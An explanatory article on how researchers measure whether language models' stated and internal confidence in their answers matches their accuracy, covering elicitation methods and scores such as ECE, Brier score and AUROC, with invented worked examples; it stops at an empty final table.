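# How well language models judge their own answers, and how calibration is measured

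## What it means for a model to assess its own answers

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After a chatbot answers a question, the user can ask how likely the answer is to be right. The model will reply, usually with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Researchers who study calibration collect many answers, establish which ones were correct, and compare the results with the stated confidence. Most of their tools are older than language models. Meteorologists have issued rain probabilities for decades, and psychologists have long asked people to rate their own judgements. Both fields had to work out what makes a probability statement good, since no single outcome can show that "70%" was true or false.

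### From token probabilities to a chat assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 85% and "Sydney" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building the answer one token at a time. The software can pick the most likely token each time, but it often draws at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The same question can then get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

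Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a model. Researchers have to ask the model for any other signal or infer it from the model's wording. Token probabilities are hard to interpret, though, because they apply to a particular piece of text, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "That would be Canberra" split the probability of a single answer, so a low probability for any one of them does not necessarily mean that the answer as a whole has a low probability.

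Developers first train the network on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until the probabilities it computes fit the words that actually follow. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since documents of both kinds exist. To turn it into an instruction-tuned model, developers train it further to follow instructions and answer users, typically on requests paired with good replies. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's preferences between replies, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

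A base model is trained to predict text. Instruction tuning then adjusts its probabilities partly toward answers that raters liked, and nothing in that process ensures that the probabilities stay accurate.

Instruction-tuned models also use a chat format, in which hidden markers assign each passage to the user or the assistant. In practice, "the model's own answer" then means the text in the assistant's part of the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) places the same answer in the assistant's part in one case and the user's in another, which changes who appears to have given it but not what it says.

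### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a model gives, in any form, that an answer is correct or that a task will succeed. The term does not imply that the model feels certain. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

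The standard illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster. In the version that *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) made familiar to statisticians, one gathers all the days for which the forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain and counts how many had rain. If the proportion is 30%, and the other forecasts hold up in the same way, the forecaster is well calibrated. Nobody needs to know the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, or even whether there is such a thing. Calibration defined this way is a property of a collection of statements, so whether a single answer given with 80% confidence is right or wrong reveals almost nothing about it.

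Dawid added that good calibration is not enough to make forecasts good. A forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would not show which days were more likely to be wet. They would lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (or wet days from dry ones), regardless of how high confidence is overall.

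*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows the difference with an imaginary place where it rains every other day. The table compares three ways of forecasting its weather.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain on wet days | Stated chance of rain on dry days | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 0% | Perfect | Perfect |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | Perfect | None |
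| Timid | 75% | 25% | Poor | Perfect |

The undecided forecaster always says 50%, and half of those days are wet, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The timid forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities. Wrong probabilities are much easier to fix. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can see that it always rained when the timid forecaster said 75%, and can read "75%" as 100% from then on. Reinterpreting the undecided forecaster's 50% can't help in the same way, because the number is the same for wet and dry days.

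Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme case. They imagine someone who attaches 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person has perfect discrimination, which the paper calls by the psychologists' term "metacognitive sensitivity", but very poor calibration, so a user who trusted the answers given 99% confidence would be wrong every time. They conclude that both properties are vital, because poor calibration leads users to misinterpret the confidence score, and with zero discrimination the score doesn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

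Calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, and argue that the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is far more useful because it flags its errors. They are right about the usefulness, but calibration, which they name as the difference between the models, is not enough to provide it. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would flag no errors. To flag them, its confidence must tend to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

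Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes the measure from psychology, where researchers had long applied it to people. A model with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70% is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A forecaster who predicts "rain" or "dry" each day with 75% confidence and is always right is underconfident by 25 points. Because the measure is an average, a model can score zero and still be badly calibrated. If it is too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, the two errors may cancel.

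In everyday speech, uncertainty is the opposite of confidence, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for how belief is spread over all the possible answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 40%, the other 60% may be on a single alternative or divided among fifty. Confidence in the chosen answer is the same in both cases and helps a user decide whether to accept it. The spread is more relevant to whether the model should decline to answer or look something up.

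A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous, which more knowledge would not resolve, or because it lacks a fact that a search would supply. The usual measures of calibration do not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

### Three questions to put to a model

In the most common self-assessment, researchers ask the model whether an existing answer is correct. The model may have just produced the answer, or the researchers may have supplied it. Michael and colleagues, for instance, include a test in which the model only states its confidence in supplied answers, about half of them deliberately false.

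A model can judge whether a given answer is correct, or predict whether it will succeed at a task before attempting it. An early paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), distinguished P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, from P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, with no particular answer in view. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut call the two kinds of judgement after-the-fact and in-advance confidence. They note that researchers have paid much less attention to in-advance confidence, although it is the kind that matters when a failed attempt costs money or does damage, because it bears on whether to begin.

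Because text generation is partly random, a model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. If it succeeds six times out of ten, its expected accuracy on that problem is 60%, even though each solution it writes is either right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish calibration about a response from calibration about a capability, meaning the model's expected accuracy on a problem over repeated tries. Calibration about a capability is useful for deciding whether to give a model a type of problem, while calibration about a response is useful for judging a solution it has already written.

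On long tasks, the distinction depends on when the model makes its estimate. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) extends the 2022 idea from recalling facts to agents' work. It compares estimates made before the work, of whether the agent will succeed, with estimates made once there is a solution to examine, of whether that solution is correct.

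Both questions can be checked against an answer key, an independent record of which answer is correct. The key is a list of answers for a quiz, a verified final result for a mathematics problem, and a set of tests for code. For a prediction about a task, the key is the outcome of the attempt. Open-ended writing is harder to check because a summary or a letter of condolence has many acceptable versions. Researchers have to decide what "correct" means for such writing before they can measure calibration.

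A model acts as a judge when it says which of two responses or positions is better, including when one of them is its own. If the two are different solutions to an equation and only one is right, the model should choose that one, and a researcher with an answer key can count how often it does. If both are right, the key can't rank them, and the model has to compare qualities such as clarity or elegance. For two essays, two pieces of advice or two opposed views on a moral question, there may be no answer key at all. Researchers can use human ratings instead, but these record what people preferred, and people disagree.

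If a model compares its own responses with a rival's and picks its own 70% of the time, it may be biased towards itself, which researchers call self-preference, or its responses may really be better in 70% of the pairs. The 70% figure alone is consistent with both explanations. With an answer key, one can check how often the model picked its own response when the rival was right.

### What depends on the answers

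Users cannot check everything, and a model's confidence is one of the few clues they have about what to check. Servajean and Servajean describe the favourable case, in which people check only the outputs that the system reports as unreliable. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant, so a badly calibrated model leads them to check the wrong answers. A model that hedges every sentence is no better, because it gives users no reason to check one claim before another.

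Some evidence suggests that a model's signals of confidence influence people. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how people use AI advice, participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which is about people who search for information through chatbots, cites earlier work in which users of such a tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. If many people already check little, a misleading signal of confidence may lead them to stop checking altogether.

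An agent may have no person to warn when it is unsure. At each step it has to decide whether to go ahead, gather more evidence or ask for help, and Hu and colleagues argue that one misjudged step can spoil everything after it. An overconfident agent skips searches it needs, while an underconfident one wastes time and computing power searching for answers it could have given directly.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model to score the outputs of competing systems, and developers use models to write and select training text for new models. The grading model's errors then affect the published rankings, and mistakes that a model states confidently enter the next model's training data. When a model grades its own responses, any bias in its own favour directly affects the score.

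At least one developer, Anthropic, has made calibration an explicit aim. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list calibration among the components of honesty and write that a model should not convey beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". It is surprisingly hard to find out whether any model meets this standard. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave a figure for calibration.

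## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model

A researcher asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?", the model answers "Canberra", and the researcher wants a number for how likely that answer is to be right. There are many ways to get one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them in medical consultation alone, though most are variations on a few basic methods. The same answer can come out of them with very different numbers. (All figures for the Canberra question are invented.)

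Several of the methods go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic paper released a few months before ChatGPT. Its experiments used almost entirely base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### The token probability of the answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. For a question about Australia's capital, the researcher lists the options as (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra and (C) Melbourne, and records the token probability of each letter at the point where the answer should start. If "B" has a probability of 80%, the model's confidence in Canberra is 80%. Because a single-token letter stands for each option, different wordings of the same answer don't split the probability.

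In 2022, the probabilities that the largest base models assigned to answer letters matched how often they were right across a wide range of tests, including one built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. It was poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, or when researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

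Even when the answer is a single letter, researchers can calculate the model's confidence in two ways. Suppose "B" gets 40%, "A" gets 10%, and the other 50% goes to words that might begin a sentence, such as "The". The confidence in "B" is 40% using the raw probability, or 80% counting only the letters. Researchers report both under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for five small instruction-tuned models. The choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.149 on average. Part of that change came from an inconsistency in how they identified the model's answer, and without it the figure was 0.114.

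When a question has no answer options to choose from, the answer may be several tokens long. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities penalises long answers, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 64% and 100%, the product is 64% and the geometric mean is 80%.

The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five instruction-tuned models had already given and computed the token probability of each after different prompts. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed. AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing), rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

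Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, probably because an instruction-tuned model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence. "Canberra" is then an improbable first word, even if the sentence is very likely to name Canberra. Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a similar problem, because the first token belongs to the reasoning. Some commercial services do not provide token probabilities.

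### P(True): judging a proposed answer

To obtain P(True), the researcher writes a new prompt containing the question and the line "Proposed Answer: Canberra", then asks the model whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "A". Because this requires the probability of only one letter, the method can be applied to answers of any length, including whole computer programs.

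Without worked examples in the prompt, the 2022 base models gave P(True) values that were close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers ("Canberra, Sydney, Canberra...") before asking about one of them also helped, although less for programs and worked mathematics. With examples, answers given a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

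Models judged their own answers less accurately than options written by people. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model's own wrong answers are plausible to the model, because it generated them. If it wrongly answered "Sydney", it had probably already given "Sydney" a fair amount of probability.

The name P(True) now covers several procedures, so two papers that report results for it may have measured different things. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the token probability of "A", as in the original. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also describes asking the question many times and counting how often the model replies "True". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model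 to state the probability.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK) estimates, from the question alone, how likely a model is to answer correctly. The 2022 researchers had each model answer every training question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. If a model correctly answered "Canberra" 27 times, the target for that question was 90%. They then added a small extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the target.

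The model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. The model did much worse on kinds of task it had not been trained on. AUROC was 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for supplying the last word of a passage, and the predictions were mostly too low. Training on those tasks as well raised the figures to 0.88 and 0.85.

P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%.

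A high P(IK) may just mean that the question is easy. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could answer. So P(IK) reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly. Lucky guesses also count as successes. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

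### What "mostly" meant, and what changed

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) showed that base models could give useful and often well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was right. The estimates depended on a suitable format, examples in the prompt, and tasks that resembled the training tasks. In a quick test of a model trained with human feedback, the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answer letters were badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, which made them less extreme, largely fixed the problem. The researchers warned that some of their methods might not work as well on such models.

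Nearly all the models people use today have had further training of this kind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities of four such models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Before any correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 24 and 39 percentage points. Discrimination was moderate, with AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. The study did not include the corresponding base models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the extra training.

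Instruction tuning also made it easier to get a confidence figure, because a chat model asked for one will usually reply with a number. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that these numbers were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the model's samples. Kim and Kang report that some researchers have since found token probabilities better for less common questions, and some have found agreement among samples better than stated numbers.

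### Verbalized numbers and phrases

A researcher can ask the model for its answer and confidence together, and get a reply such as "Canberra, 95%", or show the model its answer in a second prompt and ask for a rating. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the second method, with a scale from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Kumaran and colleagues instead offered ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the range. Both methods work through an ordinary chat window.

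The stated number is generated text, however, and models give some numbers far more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

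Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones relative to the model's ability at the task, with 1 meaning that nothing was lost. A scale from 0 to 20 scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than one from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models crowded their replies near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, one model gave numbers clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies.

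The improvement from using the 0 to 20 scale is modest, and the tests covered only short questions and school mathematics. Still, the experiment makes it hard to take a stated "95%" literally, because a model that gives 95 on one scale and whose ratings cluster near the top of another is partly repeating familiar numbers.

Researchers can avoid the rounding by reading the token probabilities of the digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model's reply begins with "0." and the researcher records the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so "9", which covers 0.90 to 1.00, counts as 0.95. If "9" has a probability of 60% and "8" has 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. This gives a finer scale, but it again requires access to token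 probabilities.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence figure. Meyer and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, about a fixed set of answers, using prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. In a system that accepts any answer above 80% confidence, rewording the prompt would have reversed the decision on 4% to 9% of answers.

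A model asked for its confidence sometimes doesn't give a usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Mistral-7B, a small open model, almost never gave one on three of their five tests when the original question was worded in one particular way. On one test, only 0.2% of replies were usable. With three other wordings, at least 80% of replies were usable in most cases. The researchers limited replies to eight tokens, so a model that began with a full sentence could have been cut off before it gave a number. Averages of stated confidence leave out replies without a number, and a single overall figure can hide how many are missing.

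### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. If eight of ten answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, the confidence in Canberra is 80%. The model doesn't have to judge its own answers, and the researcher needs only their text.

Counting requires a way to tell which answers are the same. Comparing the words is usually enough for short answers, but it would treat "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital city is Canberra" as different. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead groups answers by meaning. The method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other.

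Once the sampled answers have been grouped by meaning, researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. The simplest version uses only counts. It multiplies each group's share of the answers by the natural logarithm of that share, adds the results and reverses the sign. With eight answers in one group and two in another, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and 2.30 if all ten differ. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* converts entropy into a confidence figure that is 1 when entropy is 0 and falls smoothly as entropy rises.

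Semantic entropy has a single value for each question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would both get 0.50 in this example. A simple count distinguishes them by giving one answer 80% and the other 20%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models were early open ones such as LLaMA 2, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

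For longer texts, the researchers split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. They used this method to check 150 claims in biographies written by GPT-4, where regenerating a sentence might have produced one about a different part of the person's life.

Checking for agreement can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer Sydney in all ten samples and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for such errors. Meyer and colleagues found several when they compared each model's answers to 99 trivia questions with three further samples per answer. All three samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These numbers are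 small, but they show that even a recent model can be wrong when all its samples agree.

Grouping can fail too. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in different groups and reported uncertainty although the answers did not conflict. Sampling also requires more computation, which *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts at about a factor of ten.

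### Probes of internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these activations to make a prediction. To build one for confidence, a researcher records the activations while the model answers many questions, marks each answer right or wrong using an answer key, and fits the probe to predict which answers are right. When the model answers a new question with "Canberra", the probe uses the activations at that word to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

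*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared probes with other methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.55), because 97.7% of its replies were at or near the maximum. A measure based on the probabilities for the first token of the reply reached 0.70. Probes ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read, and the best one read a middle layer at the end of the answer. The activations evidently carried information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

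Probes need access to the network's internals and a set of marked answers, and they may not work on new kinds of question. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, its performance dropped. But probes can save computation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* notes that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy needs only one pass through the model.

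Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, far above the score of every other method. That figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires already knowing the answer.

### Where the methods disagree

Stated confidence and token probabilities disagree most when small models answer hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option test, and the models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. A second wording of the request for confidence gave the same pattern. On four easier tests, neither method was consistently better calibrated.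 The result is therefore a reason to distrust the stated confidence of small models on questions they mostly get wrong, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is always the worse measure.

The table compares how well the methods separated right answers from wrong ones in five studies. The figures are AUROC.

| Study | Models | Stated confidence | Token probability | P(True) | Agreement | Probe |
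|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Early open models | – | 0.69 (entropy of exact wordings) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.70 (entropy of first token) | – | – | 0.62–0.84 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four models, including GPT-4o | 0.53–0.60 | 0.63–0.75 | – | – | 0.59 (one model) |
| Kim and Kang | Five small open models | 0.70 | 0.57 or 0.76, depending on the prompt | – | – | – |
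| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.94 | – | 0.96 (stated) | 0.79 | – |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | 0.96 | – | 0.92 (stated) | 0.77 | – |

No method is best in every study. Stated confidence performs close to chance in two of the studies and excellently in another. Newer models may be better at it, but the studies also used different questions. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models wrong options designed to look plausible, while Meyer and colleagues used trivia that both models got right more than 90% of the time, which left very few errors to detect. Meyer and colleagues also measured agreement with only three extra samples, so the score could take just four values. Kim and Kang show that the ranking of methods can depend on the procedure even when the models and answers are the same. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, whether token probability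 or stated confidence did better depended on the prompt used to read the token probability.

The methods may also capture different information. Kumaran and colleagues first asked four models questions without letting them decline, and recorded both the token probability and the stated confidence. They then asked the same questions with "5" as an extra choice for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time.

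Both measures predicted which questions a model would decline, and the two together predicted this better than either alone. They were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43. Stated confidence was worse than the other measure at predicting whether an answer was right, but it still helped predict whether the model would decline. Researchers who want to know when a model will decline therefore have a reason to collect both.

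In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither measure added much to what the activations already contained. To test whether these activations influence the decision to decline, the researchers calculated their average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it as the model processed new questions. Gemma declined 67% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

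That is strong evidence that the activations affect the decision, but less clear evidence that they represent confidence. The researchers defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining, so the adjustment may also have directly raised or lowered the probability of "5".

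## How calibration is scored

To score calibration, researchers combine a model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was right. The usual scores measure different things and can give conflicting results even on ten answers. As an invented example, suppose three models each answer ten questions and each get six right.

| Model | Answers given 0.9 confidence | Answers given 0.6 confidence |
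|---|---|---|
| A | 5, of which 3 right | 5, of which 3 right |
| B | 5, of which 5 right | 5, of which 1 right |
| C | None | 10, of which 6 right |

Model A is right equally often at both confidence levels, so its confidence doesn't help predict which answers are correct. Model B is right much more often when its confidence is higher. Model C gives every answer the same confidence.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and overconfidence

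To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin becomes one point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the diagram to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Model A has one point below the diagonal (0.9 confidence, 0.6 accuracy) and one on it. Model B has one slightly above (0.9, 1.0) and one far below (0.6, 0.2). Model C's only point is on the diagonal.

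ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the points' vertical distances from the diagonal, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Model A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, Model B's is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, and Model C's is 0. Machine-learning researchers usually cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) for ECE, although the measure is slightly older than the paper. The paper reported that neural networks' calibration was getting worse even as they made fewer classification errors.

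ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy). Models A and B both have a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.6, so both are overconfident by 0.15. Model B's overconfidence is less than its ECE because its underconfidence at 0.9 cancels part of its overconfidence at 0.6. Model C's overconfidence is zero.

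### The Brier score and the log score

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who chose their forecasts to suit the grading system. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would give them no reason to do so. In its usual modern form it is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

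Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A right answer given 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. Model A's score is therefore (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.285. Model B scores 0.165 and Model C 0.24. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave 0.5 confidence would score 0.25.

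Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as both "rain" and "no rain", so for yes-or-no events it gives twice the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, rain fell on three of the ten occasions. His forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

To see why the Brier score can't be gamed, suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The expected score is:

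p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p, so the model can do no better than to state the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if, as here, every other stated probability scores worse.

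Some sensible-looking scoring rules are improper, meaning that a model can expect a better score by misstating its confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% confidence but only 0.40 for stating 100%. Developers also use proper scoring rules as rewards in training, where an improper rule like this one would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

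The log score is also strictly proper. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

log score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Under the log score, models A, B and C score 0.83, 0.47 and 0.67, which ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. The two scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer adds at most 1 under the Brier score, but under the log score it adds 2.30 at 0.9 confidence, 4.61 at 0.99, and an infinite amount at 1.0. Some models often state 100% confidence and are sometimes wrong, so researchers have to cap stated confidence below 100% before applying the log score.

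*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent work treats lower scores as better.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

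resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Here cₖ is one of the confidence values the model uses, nₖ is the number of answers given that value, aₖ is the accuracy of those answers, and a is the model's overall accuracy. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.24 for all three models.

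In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gives a simpler way to see where the parts come from. Replacing each of Model B's confidence values with the accuracy observed at that value, so that 0.9 becomes 1.0 and 0.6 becomes 0.2, lowers its Brier score from 0.165 to 0.08. This improvement of 0.085 is the reliability term. A forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy, 0.6, scores 0.24. The recalibrated score is 0.16 lower, and this difference is Model B's resolution.

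The same procedure changes both of Model A's confidence values to 0.6. Its score improves from 0.285 to 0.24, and the model becomes identical to Model C. Model A has no resolution, and the forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert note that recalibration can't create any.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

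Each model has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and the other 4 are ties, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Model A orders 6 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly and ties on 12, which gives 0.50. For Model C, every pair is a tie, which also gives 0.50.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is another way to calculate the same figure. Suppose a user accepts only answers above some confidence cut-off. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the pairwise probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of Model B's values would leave its AUROC unchanged.

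| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
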